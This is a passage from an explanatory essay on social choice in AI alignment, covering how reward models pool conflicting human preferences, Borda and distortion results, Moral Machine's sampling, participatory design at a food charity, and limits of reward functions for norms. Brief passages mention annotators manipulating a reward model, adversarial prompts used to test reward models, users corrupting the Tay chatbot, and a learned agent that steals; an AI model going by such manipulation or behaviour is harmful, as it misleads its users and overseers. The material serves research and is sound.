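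Noothigattu and colleagues generated random data sets with three options and a consistent majority order. The Thurstone-Mosteller model ranked the options differently from the majority in 17.8% of them, and the logistic version did so in 16.6%.

Separability can fail when two data sets are combined. Suppose two wings of the building each prefer the lift to the corridor by 6 answers to 4. The first wing also prefers the corridor to the stairs by 100 to 1, while the second prefers the stairs to the lift by 100 to 1. A model fitted to either wing alone ranks the lift above the corridor. When one model is fitted to both wings' answers, the two 100-to-1 majorities put the corridor above the stairs and the stairs above the lift, so the corridor beats the lift by almost 2 points. These failures were less common, occurring in about 1.5% of random pairs of data sets with three options.

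Noothigattu and colleagues consider these failures sensible, because the model departs from a weak preference in order to match a strong one. That is a good defence when one person gives all the answers, since a 10 to 1 split is better evidence of what that person wants than a 3 to 2 split. In a population, a 10 to 1 split may show only that more people agree, and each of them may care very little.

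### When even unanimity fails

The results for those four conditions assume that every option has its own score. Reward functions usually calculate scores from features instead, which makes matters worse. Ge and colleagues call this setting linear social choice and show that the logistic model and a broad family of related methods fail basic conditions in it, including Pareto efficiency.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Of 100 residents, 60 like to see the robot in the courtyard and 40 dislike it. All 100 would also slightly prefer it to use less electricity. Everyone answers three questions, each comparing a route with a standard one:

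- The route has 10 more metres of courtyard. The 60 who like this choose it.
- The route has 5 more metres of courtyard but uses 20 more units of electricity. The same 60 choose it, because everybody cares more about the courtyard.
- The route uses 1 unit less electricity. All 100 choose it.

The logistic model that best fits these answers gives +0.046 for each metre of courtyard and +0.004 for each unit of electricity used. If two routes differ only in electricity, the model therefore scores the more wasteful one higher, which nobody wants. Based on courtyard length alone, the model would predict that 5 metres attracts fewer people than 10 metres. In these answers 5 metres attracts just as many, so the best fit attributes part of the attraction to the extra electricity.

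Averaging the residents' individual weights can't cause this error, because if every resident's model scores one route above another, the average must too. This is an advantage of fitting a model to each person before combining the models, but accurate individual models require enough answers from each person.

According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Ge and colleagues restored the conditions by adapting a voting rule to the linear setting. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that violates Pareto efficiency and majority consistency less often than the usual logistic fit. It also works when people have ranked only some of the options, or when majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

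### Pooled scores are Borda scores

Developers also usually pool judgements when they build a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons of texts. They then use its scores to train a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a reward model learns when there is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who is answering.

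The fitted scores provably rank the options by Borda count, defined here as the average probability that an option beats another option. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give every option its own score.

Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose that 80% of users are in this majority and lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. The average user gains

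0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points

so the chatbot should mention the grant if the goal is to maximise the average benefit. But 80% of comparisons go against mentioning it, and the reward model learns to leave it out.

More comparisons would not help, because a person who gains 10 points from an option and a person who gains 0.1 points give the same answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method using only comparisons can always recover even the order of the average benefits. Such a method can recover the order in some cases, such as when the differences between people act like the same kind of random noise on every option. The Pell Grant example isn't one of those cases, because the grant matters far more to some students than to others.

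They also see a risk in the opposite policy of counting strength of feeling in full, because a small group with extreme preferences could outweigh everyone else. For example, a few residents who were furious about any noise could keep the robot from delivering anything.

Borda also gives people a reason to lie. When the residents of flats 12, 3 and 20 voted on the robot's route, the back stairs got 4 points, the lift 3 and the corridor 2. The resident of flat 3 preferred the lift, then the stairs, then the corridor. By ranking the stairs last instead, this resident could create a three-way tie at 3 points each and give the lift a chance of winning. Annotators who understand how a reward model works could manipulate it in a similar way.

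The choice of comparisons also affects the result. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses a Borda score that weights each rival option by how often it appears in the data, so an option can score higher just because the researchers included many weak options for it to beat.

### How much can be lost?

Distortion measures how much average benefit a rule can lose, in the worst case, when it uses only comparisons between options. It is the largest possible ratio of the highest average benefit any option could bring to the average benefit of the option the rule picks. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always picks an option with the highest average benefit.

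*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that Borda's distortion is at most

β × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

where β measures how reliably people choose the option that benefits them more, with benefits on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit is 2.16 when β is 1 and 5.07 when β is 5. In the second case, Borda could in principle deliver only about a fifth of the best possible average benefit. The 2025 paper had already shown that Borda's distortion can come close to β when β is large, so there is little room to improve the limit.

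More reliable answers make the worst case worse because random errors provide information about how strong people's preferences are. Someone who chooses a route 55% of the time probably doesn't care much, while someone who chooses it 95% of the time probably does. If everybody always picked what was better for them, weak and strong preferences would produce exactly the same answers.

These are worst cases, and researchers disagree about how much they matter in practice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 survey, lists a reply to the 2025 paper. The reply's title includes the claim that RLHF "Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

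### Letting the models vote separately

The food charity that Kahng and colleagues worked with fits a separate model to each voter's roughly 100 comparisons instead of pooling them, then combines the models' rankings by Borda count. A small example shows why Borda is less affected by errors in the models' predictions than majority-based rules are.

Suppose ten organisations, including a shelter and a pantry, could receive a donation. Of 100 voters, 55 rank the shelter first and the pantry second. The other 45 rank the pantry first and the shelter last. The shelter beats the pantry by 55 votes to 45.

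A voter model is more likely to confuse two options that the voter ranks next to each other than two at opposite ends of the list. If the models swap the shelter and the pantry for 20% of the first group and none of the second, 11 votes move from the shelter to the pantry, which wins by 56 to 44. A larger electorate would make this wrong result more certain, because the percentages would be almost the same with a hundred thousand voters.

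Under Borda, the top organisation on a list gets 9 points and the last gets none. The true totals are 495 for the shelter and 845 for the pantry. Each swap moves one point from the shelter to the pantry, so the predicted totals are 484 and 856, and the pantry still wins.

But Borda gives the same result with and without errors partly because it picks the pantry even when there are no errors, although 55% of voters put the shelter first. Anyone who thinks that majority should decide the outcome will not be reassured by the pantry's secure lead. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that their results for the two kinds of rule are not directly comparable, since each kind measures the gap between options differently.

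The choice of rule matters less if the voters' rankings agree closely enough. A summary model always produces rankings that pass the strict test of swap dominance, but real residents' rankings often fail it. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) studies two weaker tests. One option majority-dominates another if at least as many voters prefer it as prefer the other. It position-dominates the other if, for every position on the list, at least as many voters rank it there or higher as rank the other there or higher.

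The three residents' rankings fail the strict test, but the stairs still position-dominate both other routes. Each route has one first place, and all three residents put the stairs in their top two, while two put the lift there and one puts the corridor there. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that every rule that awards points by position respects this dominance, so the stairs win or tie for first under all such rules, including plurality and Borda.

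Majority dominance is harder to respect. When majority preferences form a cycle, every option loses to another. Several well-known rules can then choose an option and leave out another that a majority prefers to it. If the rankings align, many rules agree on the winner, and the designer can defend the decision without defending a particular rule.

### Demonstrators who share a standard

People's demonstrations can also conflict. The MORAL system learns a separate reward function from each demonstrator. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) instead give everybody's demonstrations to a single IRL algorithm.

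The paper assumes the teachers are like-minded. Each teacher acts perfectly according to their own weights, which equal one shared set of true weights plus independent random noise. The justification comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who compared morality to grammar. Speakers of a language share its rules but break them when distracted or forgetful, and people may depart from a shared morality in the same way.

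Under this assumption, an algorithm that matches the teachers' average features, such as Abbeel and Ng's method or maximum entropy IRL, scores almost as well by the shared weights as copying one randomly chosen teacher for a whole trip. With ten features, the guarantee requires about 266,000 teachers to be 95% sure of coming within 0.1 points per step.

Doing as well as a random teacher may not be very good. Suppose the shared standard gives speed and quiet equal weights of 1, and the building has these three routes:

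| | Speed | Quiet | Total by the shared standard | Porters who take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle route | 1 | 1 | 2 | 22% |
| Fast route | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Quiet route | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 39% |

In the last column, each porter's two weights are assumed to vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. Most porters then care too much about either speed or quiet and miss the best route. Copying a randomly chosen porter gives the best route only 22% of the time, and a vote on the porters' favourites would rank the best route last.

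Noothigattu and colleagues' algorithm for single decisions like this one searches for the shared weights that would produce the observed split once normally distributed noise is added. In simulations with 500 teachers and options of this kind, it reliably found the best option in many cases where most teachers chose something else. The learner therefore did better than its teachers, as people hope when they say that mistakes cancel out.

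This isn't always possible, even with infinitely many like-minded teachers. The paper constructs a case in which two different sets of shared weights produce exactly the same mix of behaviour but make different actions best. No algorithm can tell from that behaviour which action to choose, and in the worst case none can do better than copying a random teacher.

Without the assumption that the porters are like-minded, the same percentages could mean that 39% of them really believe in speed, 39% in quiet and the rest in compromise. The algorithm would still report a shared standard that favours the middle route, although 78% of the porters reject it. That route may be a good compromise, but the algorithm would have treated a moral disagreement as a set of slips.

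The assumption also doesn't guarantee that the shared standard is good. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that learning from people whose values don't centre on a reasonable moral system may lead to undesirable behaviour.

### One function or several?

A single function is quick to evaluate and ranks any two options the same way regardless of what other options are available. If people's errors are independent, combining many answers also removes much of the noise.

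*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) rejects the idea that averaging judgements cancels out moral mistakes. In a famous contest, the mean of many guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the truth. But an ox's weight can be checked with a scale, and the paper argues that morality has no single answer of this sort. It points to prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe, so averaging people's judgements there would preserve the prejudice.

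The objection works even if moral questions do have right answers, because averaging can't remove an error that people share.

Keeping several functions stops the system from presenting a divided population as a single uncertain person, though it does not correct a shared prejudice either. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep separate functions for clusters of people with different values. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, has the reward model give each text a range of possible scores instead of one.

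They tested it on pairs of chatbot answers. People had chosen the more helpful answer in half the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half, but the training data did not label which was which. For one version of the model trained on the helpfulness comparisons alone, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% for harmlessness alone and 53% for the mixture. This drop revealed a conflict in the mixed data.

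The range of scores can also affect decisions. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary pooled model scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of the prompts. Another version of the distributional model did so for 13% when the researchers judged each answer by a score near the very bottom of its range. That version's accuracy at recognising helpful answers was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

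Judging by the lowest scores gives great power to whoever objects most strongly. This makes sense for dangerous instructions, but in the apartment building, a few residents who object to every route could prevent the robot from being used at all.

Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use scores. It looks for a policy, possibly a random mixture of options, that no other policy beats in a majority of comparisons. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* relates this family of methods to an old voting rule called maximal lotteries. When majority preferences form a cycle, this approach can handle them by mixing the options. But if 70% of residents prefer the corridor to the lift and there are no other routes, the robot always takes the corridor, so the minority gets even less than it would from averaging.

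Somebody has to decide how much each person or group counts, however many functions the designers keep. At the food charity, the donors, recipients, volunteers and employees chose the weight of each group themselves. Staff can click on a recommended organisation to see the average rank each group's models gave it and tell whether the groups agreed.

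## Whose judgements are in the data?

The food charity's donors, recipients, volunteers and staff could divide the voting power among themselves only because somebody had already decided to ask those four groups. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) distinguishes three choices in making a machine follow society's ethical views: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) observes that researchers who try to align AI with human values often combine people's views only implicitly. Designers can just as easily settle standing by accident, for example by putting a questionnaire on a website.

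Seth Baum, who proposed the three choices, argues that designers can't leave them to the machine. It could survey people about who should have a say, but somebody would first have to tell it whom to survey. Similarly, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men, who already had it, voted to give it to them.

Suppose a self-driving car learns how fast to drive from the settings its passengers choose. If they choose to go fast, they get home sooner, but everybody else has to breathe the extra pollution without having had a say. Baum cites a study in which a self-driving car's energy efficiency varied by 13% depending on its programming.

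### Who came to Moral Machine

Moral Machine opened in English in June 2016, and the researchers had added nine more languages by March 2017. They relied on the site going viral instead of drawing a sample, and visitors who finished a session could share a summary of whom they had spared and sacrificed. When Awad and colleagues published their analysis in 2018, they had collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

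Of the 492,921 visitors who also filled in an optional survey about themselves, about 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had a college education. Awad and colleagues suggest that the visitors resemble the tech-savvy people who are likely to buy self-driving cars first. That makes their opinions useful to a carmaker who wants to know what will sell, but a car can also hit people who would never buy one, and those people have little say in a sample of likely customers.

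The researchers measured each preference as a gap between two probabilities. Visitors spared the younger group about three times in four, 49 percentage points more often than the older group. The gap between staying on course and swerving was only 6 points. Visitors' own age, education, sex, income, politics and religion made little difference to these preferences. For instance, men and women both tended to spare female characters, though women did so more often.

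Countries differed more noticeably. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and had an algorithm group them by the similarity of their preferences. It produced three clusters:

| Cluster | Main members | Distinctive preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Between the other two on age and status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and others | Weaker preference for the young and for high status |
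| Southern | Latin America, France and places with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, high status, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

The table compares each cluster with the others, which can make small differences look large. In the countries that Awad and colleagues plotted, the preference for the young ranged from roughly 40 to 60 percentage points, so the younger group survived between about 70% and 80% of the time. Awad told MIT News that people broadly shared the main preferences, but to different degrees.

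Differences of degree matter when two considerations conflict. In an example with invented numbers, each extra life saved is worth 1 point in two countries, but saving a child instead of a pensioner is worth 1.2 points in one and 0.8 in the other. If a car has to hit either one child or two pensioners, a model trained on judgements from the first country spares the child, while a model trained on judgements from the second spares the pensioners.

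Some differences between countries are correlated with social conditions. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality had a stronger preference for high-status characters (a correlation of 0.41). Awad and colleagues reasonably take such patterns as a sign that the data are reliable, since careless clicking would not produce correlations with economic statistics. They also suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences. If so, a car that learned those preferences accurately would treat rich and poor pedestrians unequally because the society around it is unequal.

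### What reweighting can repair

Statisticians often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from groups it has too few of. Suppose 70 men and 30 women answer a question about the delivery robot, and 40% of the men and 60% of the women want it to take the slow route. Overall, 46% want the slow route. If half the residents are women, we can weight the women's answers to count for half the total, which raises the figure to 50%.

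This works only if the women who answered think like the women who didn't. If 80% of the women who ignored the questionnaire want the slow route, and they are the great majority of women in the building, the true figure is closer to 60%. We can't discover this by reweighting the answers we have.

Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match census data on 300 combinations of age, sex, income and education. Moral Machine had respondents in 280 of these combinations, and the missing 20 covered less than 4% of the census sample. Only the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much after reweighting, so the surplus of young men doesn't seem to explain the main American results. However, the respondents also shared an interest in answering questions about self-driving cars, and reweighting can't correct for this because the census doesn't record it. The researchers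 acknowledge this limit, and add that someone would have to repeat the reweighting for each of the other 129 countries.

Reweighting between countries raises a different problem, because it requires a decision about how much each country's judgements should count. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, so an average over respondents gives the largest group more than 4,400 times as much influence as the smallest. Weighting countries equally would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, while weighting them by population would let a few very large countries dominate. Awad and colleagues say that all three options are justifiable and open to criticism, and arithmetic can't settle the choice between them. When Noothigattu and colleagues averaged their 1.3 million voter models, each visitor counted once, so a country's influence depended on how many of its people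 had come across the website.

### No way to answer "treat them equally"

Even the right people may give different answers depending on how they are asked. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from −6% to infinity. If −6% is a yearly rate, a loss ten years away matters nearly twice as much as the same loss today, whereas at an infinite rate it doesn't matter at all. Some of the variation arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to differences in method.

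Moral Machine required visitors to choose one group or the other. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people have another option. They analysed answers from 2,352 people, drawn from US and UK samples that roughly matched each country's population. Some participants, chosen at random, had to say, for example, whether self-driving cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men, and 87.7% chose to save women. The other participants could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did.

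If the people who wanted equality had tossed a coin when they couldn't choose it, the first group would have split about 50:50. So most people seem to want cars to ignore sex, but lean towards women if they have to pick. Both answers can be sincere, since someone can believe cars should ignore sex and still favour women to break a tie.

Bigman and Gray illustrate the danger with race, which Moral Machine left out. If the website had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants self-driving cars to discriminate by race.

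Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that the first two options were worded in terms of killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The third option could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less appealing.

Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. Awad and colleagues point out that support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording on half of the questions.

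According to the reply, Moral Machine visitors could have expressed a preference for equality indirectly. Someone who thought that age should not matter could have ignored it and decided by something else, such as whether the car had to swerve. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared. This is true, but people who want a car to ignore a trait may not ignore it themselves when they have to choose. The participants who had to choose between men and women did not ignore that difference, but they had nothing else to go on, whereas Moral Machine visitors usually had something else.

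The best evidence in the reply comes from previously unpublished data. After a session, visitors could use sliders to say how important each consideration should be, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. More than 99% of those who saw the sliders moved at least one, which left 585,531 people to analyse. The most common position was equality for sex and fitness, as Bigman and Gray would predict. This was also true for social status, even though the same people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. But most people still wanted to spare the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants had chosen to treat children and elderly people equally.

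The sliders have a weakness too, because visitors may have anchored on the starting positions. Each slider started at the website's estimate of the visitor's preference rather than at the midpoint, and that estimate came from the dilemmas the visitor had just answered. Awad and colleagues found much the same pattern when they looked only at people who had moved each slider, but those people had also seen the starting position. It therefore remains uncertain whether the public wants cars to favour children, though both methods suggest that people don't want cars to consider sex, fitness or status.

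A voter model that learns only from forced choices can't distinguish a tie-break from a considered view. It turns a tie-break in favour of women into a weight on sex, just as it turns a considered view about saving more lives into a weight on the number of lives saved. In their work on kidney patients, Freedman and colleagues avoided part of this problem by first asking people which attributes should count at all.

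### A rule from fourteen experts

Germany's transport minister instead appointed a commission of fourteen people in 2016 to draw up guidelines for self-driving cars. Rule 9 of the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property.

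Moral Machine visitors agreed with rule 7. Awad and colleagues say that rule 9 clashes with the visitors' preference for saving the young, and warn that a government with such a rule will have to explain it when a car kills children. But Bigman and Gray, using a different survey, cite rule 9 as an example of the equal treatment that people want, so it is unclear whether the rule goes against public opinion.

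The Ethics Commission was even less representative than the website's visitors. Thirteen of its fourteen members were men. The members included law professors, a bishop, a consumer advocate, the president of the national automobile club, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. But unlike the visitors, they spent ten months discussing the subject and tried out the cars, according to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with the commission member Christoph Lütge. They also gave reasons that other people could criticise.

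One of these reasons is an objection to collecting votes on dilemmas at all. According to Rule 8, a real choice between one life and another depends on the details of the situation, including how the people involved behave, so nobody can write a standard answer in advance. On this view, asking more people, or asking them better questions, would not produce a program that a car should follow. A ban on using personal features, by contrast, is easy to carry out because, as Bigman and Gray point out, a car can comply by not detecting them.

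### Asking the people who run the service

The food charity that Kahng and colleagues wrote about is 412 Food Rescue, in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers offer it surplus food, its staff decide which organisation should get each donation, and volunteers drive the food there. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping the people involved design an algorithm for these decisions. Staff had often chosen recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The participants had to decide how much further a volunteer should drive to reach people in greater need.

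The 23 participants came from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Unlike Moral Machine visitors, they were judging a service they knew, and the results could affect their own work. But they too had chosen to take part, by replying to an email from the charity, and all but one were white.

Lee and colleagues took the features from earlier interviews in which the people involved explained what they thought was fair. They kept those that came up most often and had reliable data, such as travel time, local poverty and how recently an organisation had received food. They left out each organisation's type and address because participants might have used them to guess the race, sex or age of its clients. Moral Machine, by contrast, showed visitors little about the potential victims except such traits. Leaving out an organisation's type also meant that participants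 had no way to say, for instance, that shelters should come before food pantries.

Participants began by answering 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons, and many later answered another 50 to 100. An algorithm fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model to each person's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule for the same features. Fifteen people then compared the two models and chose the one that better represented their beliefs, with ten choosing the fitted model and five choosing their own rule.

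For the 14 people with complete results, the fitted models predicted 83% of new answers on average, and the handwritten rules predicted 78%. The fitted models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%. The director of a shelter and food pantry preferred his own rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, to a fitted model that predicted 90%. He thought the rule was a better statement of what he believed, because he did not trust his case-by-case answers and thought policy should follow from principles.

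Writing a rule also changed some people's views. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. When she had to assign points to size, she decided that it shouldn't matter, then answered new comparisons to check whether she could stick to that. She said that writing rules felt "robotic", while many participants found the comparisons emotional because they brought real organisations to mind. The way judgements are collected can therefore affect them, even when people know the subject well and take their time.

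All but one of the participants thought that some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they divided the votes like this:

| Group | Share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46% |
| Recipient organisations | 24% |
| Volunteers | 19% |
| Donors | 11% |

Participants gave staff the most votes because staff knew the whole operation, and gave donors the fewest because their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. Even the donors agreed. Only three staff took part in the study, so each got just over 15 votes out of 100, while each volunteer got fewer than 4.

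The people who eat the food had no direct say. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know where the food comes from, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. These employees know what their clients need, but they also have their own organisations to supply, and a pantry employee can hardly speak for hungry people whom no pantry reaches.

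When Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more fairly than the human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants said they trusted the algorithm and thought it was fair, and they became more sympathetic to the charity's difficulties. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the staff made decisions. These results are encouraging, but people who have spent months designing an algorithm may well think better of it than the clients would.

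*WeBuildAI* gave participants much more control than most surveys do, but there is no common standard for how much is enough. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) describes the field as so varied that it lacks shared principles. Two projects can both be called participatory even if one lets people set the voting weights and the other only asks for their opinions.

### Children, future people and animals

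Some of those a machine affects can't answer questions or provide useful demonstrations. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Parents can represent their children's interests in many matters, but the young sometimes have different values. Baum gives the example that young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people.

A learned reward function can give weight to people whose judgements are not in the data. Babies, girls and boys were among the characters Moral Machine visitors were most likely to spare, so a reward function learned from adults can give children's lives a very high weight. But it might give little weight to things that matter a lot to children but that adults have forgotten, such as being able to play in the street.

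Nobody can survey future people or watch what they do, so they depend entirely on the concern of people alive now. Designers have to decide who speaks for them and how many votes to allow. If humanity survives for a long time, future people could vastly outnumber us, and with one vote each they would win every dispute. With no votes, the weight given to their interests would depend on a discount rate, which the 41 studies found could be almost anything. Baum sees the same difficulty with AI systems if they ever deserve a vote, because anyone could copy them in large numbers.

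An IRL algorithm could fit a reward function to animal behaviour, for example by using a farm robot's recordings of which places cows avoid and which they return to. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't separate what somebody wants from the mistakes they make without assumptions about both. When a person walks past a beggar, we can base those assumptions on our own experience of being ashamed or distracted. Baum points out that human designers don't know what it is like to be a cow, so their assumptions would have to be sweeping.

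The alternative is to learn only from people, which makes the choice of people important. A robot that learned from the managers of a factory farm would learn to treat animals as the farm does now. Baum worries that the robot could be even worse for the animals than human farmhands, who sometimes feel sorry for them.

### The average person or a good example?

Designers also have to decide whether to learn from everybody or only from people who behave well. Oliveira and colleagues used recordings of all the players in each group, both generous and selfish, so their reward functions described the group's average. Baum quotes an older proposal by Allen, Smit and Wallach to train machines on "morally praiseworthy human behavior", which would leave many people out.

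Suppose nine of the building's ten porters push their trolleys past the room where the cleaners sleep, and the tenth goes the long way round. A model of the average porter gives the cleaners' sleep very little weight, while a model of the tenth gives it a lot.

The main argument for using everybody's judgements is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and programmers have no special right to overrule them. Using everybody's also avoids having to decide who is good. Baum considers excluding murderers and other dangerous people, but notes that ideas about who is mad or unfit have changed greatly over time, and today's ideas may be wrong too. Learning only from careful moral thinkers is risky too. The philosopher David Benatar concluded after long reflection that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out, and most people would not want a machine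 to learn from his example.

Another common argument is that a crowd is wiser than any individual. Baum replies that this requires a standard for wise answers that doesn't come from the crowd. A designer with such a standard could build it into the machine directly, or use it to pick the best people to learn from.

A system that learns from everybody can end up learning most from the people who use it most. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a persistent minority quickly taught it to be obscene. Giving each person one vote might have prevented this. But Baum warns of more drastic manipulation in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. If a machine follows the values of a whole society, someone could try to change its behaviour by changing who belongs to that society, for example through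 policies that encourage some groups to have more children.

The case for learning from good examples is strongest when most people share a fault, such as ignoring the cleaners, because an average would preserve it. People's moral judgements may also be closer to good examples than to their own behaviour. Someone who walks past the beggar every evening may admire a neighbour who stops. A machine would then come closer to what that person thinks is right by learning from the neighbour than by learning from the person's own behaviour.

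As a compromise, the residents could nominate the porters they most admire, and the robot could learn from those porters. Each resident would have a say in choosing the examples, and the robot would not have to copy anyone's bad habits. But residents who have never thought about the cleaners in the basement are unlikely to nominate a porter for letting the cleaners sleep.

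## Can a reward function express a moral judgement at all?

Suppose the residents do nominate the porter who lets the cleaners sleep, and the robot learns a reward function from that porter's trips. A philosopher could still object that a reward function can't express a moral judgement, because it reduces everything to one number, or that what porters do and what residents think don't settle what is right. These objections are independent, because a machine that stored the residents' norms perfectly in logic would avoid the first, but the norms could still be bad.

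### Forbidden or just expensive?

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe a simulated shop where an agent with $50 can buy a trinket for $30, steal it, or leave without it. Suppose, in a variation with invented numbers, that an honest customer values the trinket at only $20 and leaves it on the shelf. A learner that has seen only this choice might infer that paying and stealing each carry a penalty of 30 points for her. The table shows what happens if the penalty for stealing stays at 30 while the trinket's value and price change.

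| Trinket | Leave | Pay | Steal | What the customer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 20, price 30 | 0 | −10 | −10 | Leaves |
| Worth 60, price 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | Pays |
| Worth 60, price 45 | 0 | 15 | 30 | Pays |
| Worth 200, price 80 | 0 | Can't afford it | 170 | Leaves |

As the trinket becomes more valuable, the customer becomes willing to pay for it, but no more willing to steal it. Under the learned reward function, theft is the best choice whenever it carries a smaller penalty than paying.

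A bigger penalty only raises the value at which the agent will steal. If theft subtracts 1,000 points, the agent will still steal something worth 2,000 that it can't afford. With an infinite penalty, the agent would never carry anything out of a shop, because there is always a tiny chance that the self-checkout missed an item, and any fraction of infinity is still infinite.

Perhaps the customer would steal a drug to save a life, but would never steal for any amount of money. A weighted sum can't reproduce this, because enough money outweighs any fixed penalty. A more flexible reward function could cap the value of money at 900 points, subtract 1,000 for theft and add a million for a life saved. This part of the objection therefore applies to the weighted sums in many existing models rather than to reward functions in general. Risk is harder to deal with, because an agent that maximises expected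 reward subtracts only 500 points for a 50% chance of committing theft, so it would take that chance for 900 points' worth of money.

### Writing the norms down

Arnold and colleagues argue that more accurate reward values would not be enough, because ethical behaviour depends on intentions, reasons, norms and what the agent would have done in other circumstances, as well as on the act itself. Someone who asks a robot why it is standing in a queue may want to hear that it needs a ticket, or that this is how queues work, and a reward function contains neither answer. Different actions can also satisfy the same norm. If a patient is in pain, one person may call a nurse while another holds the patient's hand. Arnold and colleagues therefore want machines to store norms explicitly, and to maximise reward only among the actions that satisfy those norms as well as possible.

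De Font-Reaulx makes a similar objection to utility functions. A utility function can represent that Miriam values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she wants the vaccine *because* it prevents flu. If she turned out to be immune already, a machine would need to represent this connection to infer that the vaccine no longer mattered to her.

Arnold and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. The following example has the same structure as theirs. A robot carries meals from a kitchen through a lobby to the flats, and returns the same way for the next meal. In the lobby, it should go up to the flats if it came from the kitchen, and go back to the kitchen if it came from the flats. Suppose the state records only that the robot is in the lobby. Then, for any reward function, some policy that always makes the same choice there scores at least as well as the correct behaviour.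 For example, a robot that always went up would deliver one meal and never fetch another.

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) tries to demonstrate this problem with a simulation about consent. A robot should care for a patient after the patient consents and stop when the patient withdraws consent. The patient gives each of these signals on 10% of steps, and the robot has to remember the latest one. In each of 500 trials, an IRL algorithm learned from 30 demonstrations of correct behaviour. The resulting robot did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps in every trial.

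However, this example doesn't show what the researchers say it does. The robot's state also records whether it gave care on the previous step, so the robot can obey the norm by repeating its last action unless it sees a new signal. A reward function that gave 1 point for following this rule would produce the right behaviour from the first signal onwards.

The algorithm failed because it gave each of the six states a reward that didn't depend on the robot's action there. The signals are random, so the robot's action affects only whether the next state records that it gave care. Under such rewards, the same action is best in every state, so the robot will either always give care or never give it, and it will be wrong about half the time in both cases. The experiment shows a limitation of rewards that depend only on the state. The argument about the lobby doesn't have this flaw.

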